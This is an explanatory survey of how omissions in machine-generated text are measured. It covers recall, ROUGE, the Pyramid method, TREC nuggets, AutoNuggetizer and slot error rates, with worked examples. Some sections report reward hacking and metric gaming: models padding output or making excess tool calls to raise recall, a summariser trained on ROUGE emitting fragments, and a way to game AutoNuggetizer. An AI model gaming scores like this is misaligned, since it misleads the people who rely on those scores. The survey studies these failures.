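# Measuring what generated text leaves out: recall, coverage and detail benchmarks

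## What counts as an omission and how recall is calculated

Computer programs, now mostly large language models, write summaries, medical notes, image descriptions and answers to questions. People who evaluate such text usually start by looking for false statements, but a text without any can still leave out something the reader needs. An omission is information that a text should contain for its purpose but does not. Researchers measure omissions by comparing a text with an account of what it should have contained and calculating how much of that content is there. The general term for this amount is coverage.

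A man sees a doctor about a cough, and a program drafts the note from a recording of the visit. The draft contains seven facts, all true: five days of coughing, a temperature of 38.6 °C, crackles at the base of the right lung, suspected pneumonia, a prescription for doxycycline, an order for a chest X-ray, and advice to come back if his breathing gets worse. It omits his penicillin allergy, which he also told the doctor about. If the doxycycline fails and a colleague who has only the note switches him to amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, he could have a fatal allergic reaction.

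### Omission, error and selection

The allergy counts as an omission because a clinician will use the note to decide on further treatment, and the allergy bears on that decision. The man may also have talked about his daughter's wedding, but the note is better without it. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter makes the same distinction in *Dont ignore omissions!*, a post of February 2026. He says that an evaluator has to identify the content a text needs for its communicative goal, and that leaving out unimportant material is not a fault. A translation, however, should normally carry over everything in the original.

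When omissions are judged by the purpose of a text, they can include information the reader didn't ask for. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) studied answers to mental-health questions and defined an omission as missing guidance that one would reasonably expect given the question. For example, an answer about self-harm that leaves out crisis contacts has an omission, even if the person didn't request them.

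A false statement, called a hallucination when a model produces it, is a different fault from an omission. If the program had written "no known allergies", a checker could have compared that line with the recording and found the error, but an omission leaves no line to compare. In practice, the two faults can be hard to tell apart. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that correctly describes her exclusion from the succession and correctly says she became queen, but never explains how she got from one to the other. One could call the biography incomplete or a wrong answer to the request. A one-sided answer to a question on which the sources conflict is a similar case.

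### Precision, recall and the F-score

Recall is the share of items in an answer key that the text contains, and each missing item counts as an omission. The usual unit is the atomic fact, a statement small enough for a checker to judge it present or absent as a whole. Precision is the share of the text's own statements that are correct, though some metrics instead require them to match the answer key.

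Suppose the answer key for the consultation has eight items: the seven facts above and the allergy. The note then has a precision of 7/7, or 1.00, and a recall of 7/8, or 0.88.

Researchers often fold the two into one number, the F-score. With P for precision and R for recall, the University of Mannheim's *Evaluation in IR* (2020), a set of lecture slides on information retrieval, gives it as

$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

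The formula treats recall as β times as important as precision. At β = 1 it gives the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value. For example, a text with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, while a plain average would give 0.55.

Two more notes on the same visit show how much the score depends on β. The short note has three true statements: suspected pneumonia, doxycycline and penicillin allergy. The long note has sixteen statements, including all eight items in the answer key and four errors on other points.

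| Note | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (allergy missing) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Terse | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Long (four false statements) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The original note ranks first when precision and recall are weighted equally, and the long note ranks first when β = 2. The terse note ranks last in both cases, although it is the only one of the three that contains no false statements and warns of the allergy.

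### Why recall is harder to check

To compute precision, a checker needs the text and a source to test it against. In 2023, Min and colleagues had annotators split model-written biographies into atomic facts and look up each one in Wikipedia, so the facts to check came from the text itself. Min and colleagues stated that their score measures precision and not recall, so a model that writes fewer facts or declines to answer can score higher. The original note and the terse note both have a precision of 1.00.

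Recall has no ready-made list of claims to check. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), who built an omission detector for hospital summaries in *OmitEHR*, say the task is difficult because there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". Their detector ranks every sentence in the patient's record by how likely it is to belong in the summary, then checks whether the summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. A precision check has no equivalent of the ranking step. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, go further and call it practically impossible to fix a definite set of facts that an answer should include. They instead assume that a given collection of source texts contains everything important, discard what is irrelevant to the question, and measure recall against the rest. This makes the problem tractable,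 but an answer loses no points for omitting a fact that the collection also lacks.

Readers have the same problem as the checker. All ten experts interviewed for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about research papers, came across incomplete answers. They worried that someone who had not read the paper closely would never know that the answer had left out an important section.

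### Three choices behind every score

Measuring omissions requires deciding where the list of expected items comes from, what counts as a match, and how to weight and add up the items. Readers need to know all three decisions to interpret a recall figure.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the answer key for their medical benchmark from experts. They use 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Eight language models proposed possible actions for each case, good and bad, and physicians condensed some 17,000 proposals into 4,249 distinct options. Three physicians then rated each option for appropriateness and for the harm that would follow from taking it or failing to take it. Going by that description, the list seems to leave out any action that none of the models proposed. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build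 the answer key automatically. Their program retrieves documents about the question, and a language model extracts atomic facts from them. Lin and colleagues trained their detector on the records of 5,000 hospital stays, using clinicians' own summaries as the guide to what a summary should include. This takes little effort and is grounded in practice, but the detector will also rate facts that clinicians habitually leave out as unimportant.

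Matching requires judgment, starting with what counts as one fact. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that "atomic fact" has no rigorous definition, and reports that different methods split the same kind of biography into averages ranging from 20.2 to 32.9 claims. It gives the example of a sentence saying that an athlete was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986, which could be kept whole or split into medal, venue and date. A text that mentions the medal and the championships but not the year contains zero of one fact if the sentence is kept whole, and two of three if it is split.

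Many recent measures then use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether a text passes each check or is missing something. Lin and colleagues asked two internal-medicine clinicians to label 300 sentences from patient records as absent from a summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. The clinicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge built on GPT-5-mini reached 0.45 with one clinician and 0.41 with the other. Wu and colleagues set a rule for in-between cases, such as half credit for the right drug at the wrong dose.

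Weighting can matter more than either of the other decisions. Under importance weighting, some answer-key items count for more than others, and recall becomes

$$R_w = \frac{\text{total weight of the items present}}{\text{total weight of all items}}$$

Jafari and colleagues get the weights from a judge, which rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harm as 1, 8 and 24. If we apply those numbers to the consultation, with 24 for the allergy, 8 each for the diagnosis and the drug, and 1 for each of the other five items, the original note's recall drops from 0.88 to 0.47 and the terse note's rises from 0.38 to 0.89, which reverses their order. The choice of weights therefore matters. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable around those values,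 not because they estimated that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Results can also be totaled in different ways. An earlier version of the same benchmark reported the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission would cause moderate or worse harm. The original note fails under that all-or-nothing rule.

### The evidence that omissions matter

In their benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, and assessed what would happen to the patient if someone followed the advice as written. The worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Across the systems, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, typically of a necessary test, drug or referral. Wu and colleagues caution that these figures are scores against a checklist on selected cases, not rates of injury in real clinics.

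A model's caution does not remove the problem. In the earlier version of the study, Wu and colleagues compared safety with a measure they call restraint, which is close to precision. It is the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than doubtful. Safety was best at moderate levels of restraint. When they prompted GPT-5, a restrained model, to be less restrained, its safety score rose.

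Ni and colleagues also found more omissions than hallucinations when they put 2,075 mental-health questions to Llama 3.3, an open model from late 2024. Annotators found hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers and omissions in 13.2%. On questions about crisis and suicidality, hallucinations fell to 4.3% and omissions rose to 36.2%, so a check for false statements alone would have rated these among the safer answers. The questions were synthetic, and the study tested only one model. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 hospital summaries that found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

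Results outside medicine are more mixed. Jafari and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three sets of long-form questions and concluded that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for biographies and for general how-to and reference questions. On the third set, which asks for long factual answers across 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

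Research has focused more on hallucination than on omission. Reiter searched the papers of two leading conferences on language technology and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission" at ACL 2025, and 64 and 1 at EMNLP 2025. In an archive of the field's papers from early 2024, the ratio was about five to one. Searching for a single word misses work that uses other terms, such as "recall" in Jafari and colleagues and "comprehensiveness" in Dejl and colleagues, but vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain a combined ratio of 160 to 1. Reiter suspects that omission is neglected partly because it is hard to measure, since researchers tend to pick problems they already know how to measure.

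### When a measure becomes a target

Developers also use these scores to train models and to choose between them, which changes what a high score shows. If a model was not trained on recall, high recall is decent evidence that its text is informative, because informative text tends to mention what is on the answer key. Training on recall favours anything that raises it, including tricks that inform nobody. Raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming, or reward hacking when the score serves as a training reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues showed that if a model may adopt any behaviour, a stand-in reward is safe from hacking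 only in the trivial case where it or the true reward is constant. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with chemistry software in which a model rewarded only for including the necessary tool calls made 18.33 calls per question where 3.15 would do. Its recall was 98% and its precision 20%, and in 97% of runs it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. A model writing prose could similarly raise its recall by listing everything. Adding a precision term fixed the problem in the chemistry experiment, but for text it is not enough to check only that statements are correct. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded precision and detail together, and both scores rose because the model added true, general statements with little bearing on the question. Its answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with those of the model it was trained from. *Eat Your Precision*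 (2026) therefore sets a stricter test of precision, in which each part of an answer has to be necessary as well as correct.

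## Summary and question-answering contests: ROUGE, the Pyramid method and nuggets

Many of today's methods for scoring omissions come from two series of contests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in the early 2000s. The Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) compared programs that summarise news articles. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an older contest for search systems, had a track for programs that answer questions. In both, the organisers had to rank many systems over many texts, so they needed a numerical score for how much of the right content each system included.

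### ROUGE

The cheapest way to get such a number is to count words. In 2004 Chin-Yew Lin published *ROUGE*, a program that compares a summary with one or more summaries of the same material written by people, which researchers call references. Its basic score, ROUGE-N, is

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{r}\sum_{g \in r} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{r}\sum_{g \in r} \text{Count}(g)}$$

where r runs over the references and g over the n-grams in each reference. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The denominator counts all the n-grams in the references, and the numerator counts those that the summary also contains. A word that occurs once in the summary can match only once. ROUGE-N is therefore recall, with an answer key made of words instead of facts.

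Suppose the reference is "The doctor stopped the drug because it caused a rash", which has ten words and nine pairs of adjacent words.

| Sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her physician took her off the medication after she broke out in spots. | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0/9 = 0.00 |
| The doctor continued the drug because it cured a rash. | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/9 = 0.56 |

The paraphrase means the same as the reference but matches it on only one word, "the", while the other sentence reverses the meaning and scores eight times as high. Extra references help a little, because one of their writers may have used the word "medication". Contests also average scores over many articles, so a better system can still get a higher overall score. But for a single summary, a low ROUGE score is poor evidence that the summary left anything out.

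A variant called ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. It has the same weakness with paraphrase.

### Why the contests fixed the length

The formula for ROUGE-N does not include the length of the summary. Adding words can raise the score but never lower it, so a program that copied the whole article would score very well. DUC prevented this by asking every system for a summary of the same length, set in words or bytes. Under such a limit, a program must leave out some facts to include others, so recall measures how well it chooses among them.

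Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, describe how the field dropped this rule. Until 2015, researchers normally reported ROUGE recall for summaries of equal length. Later neural summarisers produced summaries of varying length, and in 2016 one group proposed replacing recall with F1, arguing that it can penalise longer summaries. Other researchers adopted F1 without further discussion.

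Sun and colleagues tested whether F1 corrects for summary length. They ran four summarisers, including one that picked sentences at random, at a range of lengths on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Recall rose with length for all four. F1 rose steeply at first, then declined slowly once summaries passed about 100 words. That decline started too late to matter for the 16 systems they went on to compare, which wrote between 43 and 85 words on average. Longer summaries usually score higher in that range, where the F1 of randomly chosen sentences rose from 0.245 to 0.296 through length alone.

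They therefore divided each system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences of the same average length. This changed several comparisons:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | F1 divided by random F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural sentence extractor | 82 | 0.409 | 1.384 |
| The same, with the sentences compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 1.473 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 1.351 |
| Pointer-generator with a penalty on repetition | 62 | 0.392 | 1.403 |

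Compression seems to damage the extractor when systems are scored on plain F1, but after the correction, the compressed version ranks third of the 16 systems. The correction also moves the pointer-generator, a neural model that can both copy words and write new ones, ahead of the baseline that copies the first three sentences. Many neural systems had failed to beat that baseline.

The correction isn't neutral either, because a short summary can more easily beat random sentences by a wide margin, as Sun and colleagues point out. A longer summary may also be more useful. When they asked people to rate the opening sentences of articles for informativeness on a seven-point scale, the average rose from 4.13 to 5.22 as the limit increased from 50 to 110 words. But a comparison at unequal lengths cannot show whether a system chose its content well or just used more space.

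Length also affects ROUGE scores for very short texts. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) tested a baseline for headline writing that copies the first few words of the text. Copying about 18 words instead of the usual eight raised its ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, more than many published improvements. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) describes two systems with nearly the same ROUGE-1 F1, even though one wrote summaries about 40% longer than the other's. It recommends reporting length as a separate aspect of quality.

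### The Pyramid method

ROUGE scores also depend on what the reference's writer chose to include. Two people who summarise the same article will include different things, and both summaries may be good. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown use this variation to estimate how important each piece of content is. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau had introduced the method in 2004.

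In the Pyramid method, annotators read several human summaries of the same material and mark where they express the same content, even in different words. Each piece of content, including any found in only one summary, becomes a content unit, weighted by the number of writers who included it. Usually a few units have high weights and many have low ones, which gives the method its name.

Here is an invented example with four writers and a story about a ferry:

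| Content unit | Weight |
|---|---|
| The ferry sank | 4 |
| Rescuers saved thirty people | 3 |
| A fire started in the engine room | 3 |
| Police arrested the captain | 2 |
| The ferry had failed a safety inspection | 2 |
| The ferry was 40 years old | 1 |
| The sea was calm | 1 |

An annotator then looks for these units in the summary under test, adds up their weights, and divides by the best total that the same number of units could have reached:

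$$\text{Pyramid score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the units in the summary}}{\text{highest total weight that } X \text{ units could have}}$$

where X is the number of units in the summary, counting any that no human writer mentioned. A summary that reports the sinking, the rescue, the arrest and the calm sea has a weight of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The best four units add up to 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12, so the score is 0.83. Two different summaries can both get 1.00, one with the sinking, the rescue, the fire and the arrest, the other with the failed inspection in place of the arrest. A comparison with a single reference would mark at least one of them down.

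With X defined this way, the score is not quite recall, because a summary that says only that the ferry sank and that rescuers saved thirty people gets 7/7, or 1.00, even though it leaves out the fire. When DUC used the method in 2005, the organisers also calculated a version in which X is the average number of units in the human summaries. That average is four in the example, so the two-unit summary drops to 7/12, or 0.58. Anyone using a Pyramid score to look for omissions needs this second version.

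In the 2004 experiments, scores became reasonably stable once the pyramid was built from about five human summaries. With only one or two, which of two summaries scored higher could depend on which human summaries were used. Annotators who worked separately agreed well on which phrases expressed the same content. The method is labor-intensive because someone must write several summaries of every article, and someone else must annotate them and every system's output.

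The Pyramid weights also measure popularity, so a fact that only one writer in four included gets a weight of 1 even if leaving it out could harm a reader. Popularity is probably a fair guide to importance in news, but it could be a dangerous one in medical notes.

### TREC's nuggets

TREC faced a harder version of the same problem in 2003, when it added questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" A good answer to such a question contains several facts, and nobody has written a set of model answers. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) describes how the contest evaluated these definition questions separately from those with a single short answer and those that require a list.

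Ellen Voorhees had worked out the scoring in a pilot, which she reports in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. For each question, a NIST assessor read all the systems' responses and a definition written by the question's author, then made a list of "information nuggets". A nugget is a fact that the assessor can judge to be either present in a response or absent. The assessor marked a nugget as vital if a good definition had to include it. The other nuggets were later called "okay". For AARP, the American seniors' organisation, the vital nuggets included its 30 million members and its minimum age of 50, and the fact that volunteers do most of its work was okay.

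Recall was easy to compute from this list, but Voorhees could not use it alone, because a system that returned the entire document collection would get a perfect score. Precision was harder because it requires counting all the facts in a response, which assessors found unworkable. For example, one response to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" contained the line "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", and it is not obvious how many facts that line contains.

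Voorhees used length instead. Each nugget in a response earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, and a response that goes over its total allowance loses precision. Let v be the number of vital nuggets in the response, V the number of vital nuggets in the answer key, o the number of okay nuggets in the response, and ℓ its length in characters. Then

$$R = \frac{v}{V}, \qquad A = 100\,(v+o), \qquad P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell \le A \\ A/\ell & \text{if } \ell > A \end{cases}$$

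and the F-score from the first section combines P and R, with β = 5. An okay nugget adds nothing to recall but does extend the allowance, so a system neither gains nor loses much by including it.

For Christopher Reeve, the assessor listed six nuggets. The three vital ones covered his acting, his accident and his treatment. The response contained the first two and an okay nugget about his work as a campaigner, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. It was within that limit, at about 170 characters. The table shows its score and what the score would have been if the system had padded the response.

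| Response | Characters | P | R | F (β = 5) | F (β = 3) | F (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As returned | 170 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.675 | 0.690 | 0.800 |
| Twice as long, no new nuggets | 340 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.673 | 0.683 | 0.759 |
| Ten times as long, no new nuggets | 1,700 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.279 |
| Ten times as long, with the treatment nugget | 1,700 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.889 | 0.755 | 0.381 |

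Doubling the length of the response lowers its score by 0.002 at β = 5. Making it ten times as long lowers the score by only about 0.07, and if the extra text happens to mention his treatment, the score rises to 0.889. The allowance favours the shorter of two responses with the same nuggets, as Voorhees wanted, but it does little to stop a system from returning a lot of text on the chance that it includes one more vital nugget. TREC lowered β to 3 in 2004, but the table shows that the long response with the extra nugget would still have scored higher than the short one.

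Voorhees called the choice of β = 5 arbitrary. It reflected the weight assessors gave to content when they scored the same responses by overall impression, and it limited the influence of a crude measure of precision. System F, whose responses averaged 936 characters, came first at β = 5, but when Voorhees gave precision more weight, system G, whose responses averaged 165 characters, rose from fourth to first.

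The pilot was small, with 25 questions and eight sets of responses, but its scores were consistent. A second assessor made a separate list of nuggets for each question, and the two resulting rankings differed only in the order of two systems with nearly equal scores. Both rankings were also in line with the assessors' overall impressions.

### Disagreement over what is vital

Once TREC used the method on a larger scale, its dependence on vital nuggets became a problem. A response with no vital nuggets has zero recall and therefore an F-score of zero, whatever else it contains. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) gives the example of a 2005 question about the F16 fighter, whose only vital nugget was that the first F16s were built in 1974. A response that described the aircraft in detail but omitted that date scored zero.

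The median score across all systems was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. When most systems get zero on a question, the score can't distinguish a useful response from a useless one, and a system's result depends partly on luck.

Lin and Demner-Fushman then asked nine more people to sort the same nuggets into vital and okay, and ranked the systems again with each person's choices. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Researchers in this field usually count 0.8 as good and aim for 0.9. The average τ between the new rankings and the official one was 0.90 for 2003, 0.92 for 2004 and 0.88 for 2005. The choice of assessor therefore made only a modest difference to how whole systems ranked, but a much larger one to the results on individual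 questions. For 2004, the number of questions with a median score of zero ranged from 29 to 49 depending on whose choices were used.

Their remedy borrows from the Pyramid method. Several assessors vote on each nugget, and its weight is its number of "vital" votes divided by the highest number for any nugget on that question. If the top nugget has ten votes, one with four gets a weight of 0.4, so including it now adds to a response's recall. Recall is calculated as the weighted recall described in the first section, and the length allowance stays the same.

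With all ten sets of votes, the average τ between the pooled ranking and each individual assessor's ranking was 0.94 for 2003 and 2004 and 0.93 for 2005. Some of that improvement is built in, because each assessor's own votes are part of the pool. Most of the gain came from adding the second assessor, and Lin and Demner-Fushman found no statistically significant improvement after that. Pooling also greatly reduced the number of questions with a median of zero. TREC adopted the method in 2006. Dang and Lin (2007) analysed the results in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* and found that combining several assessors' judgments made the evaluation more stable in practice too.

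Pooling replaces one person's opinion of a nugget's importance with an average, but it doesn't establish whether the nugget is important. The nine volunteers voted without looking at the source documents, and they weren't asked to consider why a particular reader wanted the answer.

### AutoNuggetizer

Assessors still had to write the nuggets and look for each one in every response. TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tried giving both jobs to a language model. In RAG, a program searches for documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The track had a collection of 113 million passages and 301 questions from Bing's search logs, chosen because they need long answers. Answers could be up to 400 words long. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring program, AutoNuggetizer, and compares it with NIST's assessors.

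It works in four steps:

1. A separate program, UMBRELA, uses a language model to judge which of the retrieved passages relate to the question.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, goes through those passages and keeps updating a list of nuggets. Each nugget has 1 to 12 words. The list may have up to 30 of them, in order of importance.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20.
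4. GPT-4o reads each answer and labels every nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. Partially supported nuggets don't count. For example, one question was about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. The answer stated that they captured people and sold them to European traders. GPT-4o judged that the answer fully supported the nugget "African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans", but not the nugget about waging wars to capture more. It judged the nugget about exchanging slaves for firearms to be partially supported.

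NIST's assessors scored 45 sets of answers on 56 of the questions. For 20 questions they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours each. For the other 36 they edited a draft list from GPT-4o, which took about an hour. In both cases they looked for the nuggets in the answers without seeing any model output.

Agreement was good for whole systems. The fully automatic ranking had a τ of 0.887 with the ranking from edited nuggets, which means the two put about 94% of system pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Against nuggets that people wrote from scratch, τ was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Part of this gap comes from the smaller number of questions, since τ for edited nuggets fell to 0.826 when Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 questions. They suggest that anchoring may account for some of the rest, because an assessor who starts from a model's draft ends up with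 a list that resembles the model's.

Agreement was much weaker on single questions. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems on one question at a time, the average τ with edited nuggets was 0.490, so about a quarter of pairs came out in the opposite order. Across all their comparisons of this kind, the average ranged from 0.360 to 0.539. Agreement is much higher for the ranking of whole systems because errors on individual questions largely cancel when the program averages over many. They conclude that the method is not good enough for diagnosing what went wrong with a particular answer. This matters for measuring omissions because someone checking for them is usually asking about one text.

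Some of the disagreement between GPT-4o and the assessors comes from the list of nuggets. On the 20 questions where assessors wrote their own nuggets, they called 59% of them vital, while GPT-4o called 70% of its nuggets vital. When people edited the list and GPT-4o only checked answers against it, the average τ for single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Even with this shared list, about 17% of pairs came out in the opposite order. GPT-4o also chose "partially supported" for 18.7% of the edited nuggets, compared with 6.6% for the assessors, so its scores were lower. Only one assessor worked on each question, so it is unknown how much two assessors would have disagreed, and 0.662 might be close to the agreement between people.

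Agreement was still better when people decided what an answer should contain and the model did only the matching. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Dietz, presents a prototype tool that divides the work this way. One reason Dietz gives is anchoring: experts who start from a model's suggestions may merely approve them.

AutoNuggetizer has no length allowance and no measure of precision, and Pradeep and colleagues state that it covers only recall. The 400-word limit is the only check on padding, and it is loose because a full list of 20 nuggets takes up at most 240 words. A system could run the published prompts on its own search results and submit the resulting list as its answer, with at least 160 words left for other text.

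### Training a summariser on ROUGE

Contest organisers used these scores to compare finished systems. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE to train a system, an early and unusually clear example of the effects of optimising for a coverage score.

Their model was a small neural network of the kind common before large language models. They trained it on CNN and Daily Mail articles in three ways. In the standard version, the model learned to predict the next word of a human summary. The second version continued training that model with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words from its own probabilities and another by always taking the likeliest word. Training then made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it had the lower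 one. The third version combined the ROUGE reward with next-word prediction.

They also asked people to rate summaries of 100 articles for readability and relevance (how well a summary captured the important parts of the article), each on a scale from 1 to 10. Five people rated each summary without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
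| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE-1 by almost 3 points and ROUGE-L by 3.6, but lowered readability from 6.76 to 4.18. The most common fault was a string of short, broken-off sentences at the end of the summary. One summary of an article about a Formula 1 race ends with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "In 11 races.", then single words like "And". It also describes the driver Jenson Button out-qualifying someone in a race he never started. This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the standard model's summary of the same article, which also has errors but is mostly in sentences, scored 41.58. The fragments presumably raised the score because many of their words also occurred in the reference.

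The drop in relevance is stronger evidence against ROUGE than the drop in readability, because ROUGE is meant to measure whether a summary has the right content, not its style. Raters put the model with the highest ROUGE score last for relevance. They may have marked it down partly because it was hard to read, so the loss of content could be smaller than the 0.82-point drop suggests. Still, there is no sign that the higher ROUGE score came with more information.

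The model gamed different ROUGE variants in different ways. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence. A model trained on both the ROUGE reward and next-word prediction kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and less than half of the gain in ROUGE-L, but its summaries were rated best for both readability and relevance.

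## Slot checklists for text generated from data

In data-to-text generation, a program turns structured data into sentences, as when a voice assistant looks up a restaurant in a database and describes it to the user. The data come as slots, each with a value. If the task is to state all of them, the input already serves as an answer key, so nobody has to write one, and any slot missing from the text is an omission.

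### Slot error rate

The standard score for this task is the slot error rate (SER). Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, define it as

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{added slots} + \text{missing slots} + \text{slots with a wrong value}}{\text{slots in the input}}$$

One of their examples is a venue with seven slots: the name Cotto, the type coffee shop, English food, a price of less than £20, a low customer rating, a riverside location, and The Portland Arms nearby. Suppose a program writes: "Cotto is a family-friendly coffee shop by the river, near The Portland Arms. It serves English food for less than £20." The text omits the customer rating and adds a claim about families that isn't in the data, so the SER is (1 + 1 + 0)/7, or 0.29. Recall is 6/7, or 0.86.

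A description that dropped two slots and invented none would also have an SER of 0.29, but its recall would be only 0.71. Measuring omissions therefore requires the number of missing slots as well as the total.

The definition also varies between studies. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) counted missing and redundant slots by looking for exact matches. That method can't handle yes-or-no slots such as family-friendliness, which have no value to look for in the text.

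### Omissions in the E2E restaurant data

The best-studied case is the E2E dataset, which Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) describe in *The E2E Dataset*. It has about 50,000 short descriptions of restaurants, pubs and coffee shops, written by people recruited online. Each description is paired with three to eight slots. E2E stands for "end-to-end" and refers to systems that learn to write directly from these pairs.

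The instructions let writers skip a value they considered unimportant. When Novikova and her co-authors checked 50 descriptions by hand, 11 (22%) left something out and 9 (18%) added something. The slot involved was often the venue type "restaurant". A description that calls Loch Fyne a place for French food near The Rice Boat loses little by leaving out that word, but SER counts the omission the same as a missing price.

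Dušek and colleagues later ran a script over the whole dataset and measured a slot error rate (SER) of 17.69% for the training texts. This figure is a share of slots, not of descriptions, and it counts added slots and wrong values as well as omissions.

### Cleaning the data and retraining

A system trained on these pairs often sees an input with seven slots next to a text that mentions only six. Dušek and colleagues tested whether systems learn from such examples to omit slots. They used a script to correct the inputs and left the texts unchanged. For instance, one writer had described Cotto without mentioning its food or location, so the script removed those two slots from the input. After cleaning, each input was supposed to contain exactly the slots that its text expressed.

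They then trained TGen, a small neural network from 2016, on the original data and on three corrected versions. They also tested TGen with reranking, in which the system generates several candidates and a classifier picks the one that seems to have the fewest slot errors. All versions described the same 630 inputs from the original test set. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training data | Missing slots | SER | Missing slots, with reranking | SER, with reranking |
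|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.77% | 15.94% | 4.11% | 4.27% |
| Only additions corrected | 13.08% | 13.09% | 3.04% | 3.09% |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.26% | 2.61% | 0.44% | 0.53% |
| Fully cleaned | 0.56% | 0.97% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

Almost all of TGen's errors were omissions, and most disappeared when it was trained on pairs without omissions. Cleaning the data also helped more than reranking did. Dušek and colleagues confirmed the pattern by reading 100 outputs from each reranked version. They found 22 missing slots after training on the original data, 23 with only additions corrected, 1 with only omissions corrected, and none after full cleaning.

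This is good evidence that TGen learned from its training texts to omit information, but cleaning also raised the number of distinct training inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, and the added variety may have helped. Dušek and colleagues think the improved accuracy of the texts mattered more, because the gain persisted on a test set cleaned in the same way, but they left separating the two effects to future work. Cleaning did little for a second network, SC-LSTM, which had an SER of 31.51% before cleaning and 29.37% after.

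With reranking, TGen's SER fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, but its ROUGE-L also fell slightly, from 69.17 to 67.85, so ROUGE alone would not have shown the improvement. Dušek and colleagues suggest that the lower ROUGE-L reflects a small loss of fluency. Another likely reason is that the human references omit slots too, so a complete description matches them less closely.

### Deciding whether a slot is present

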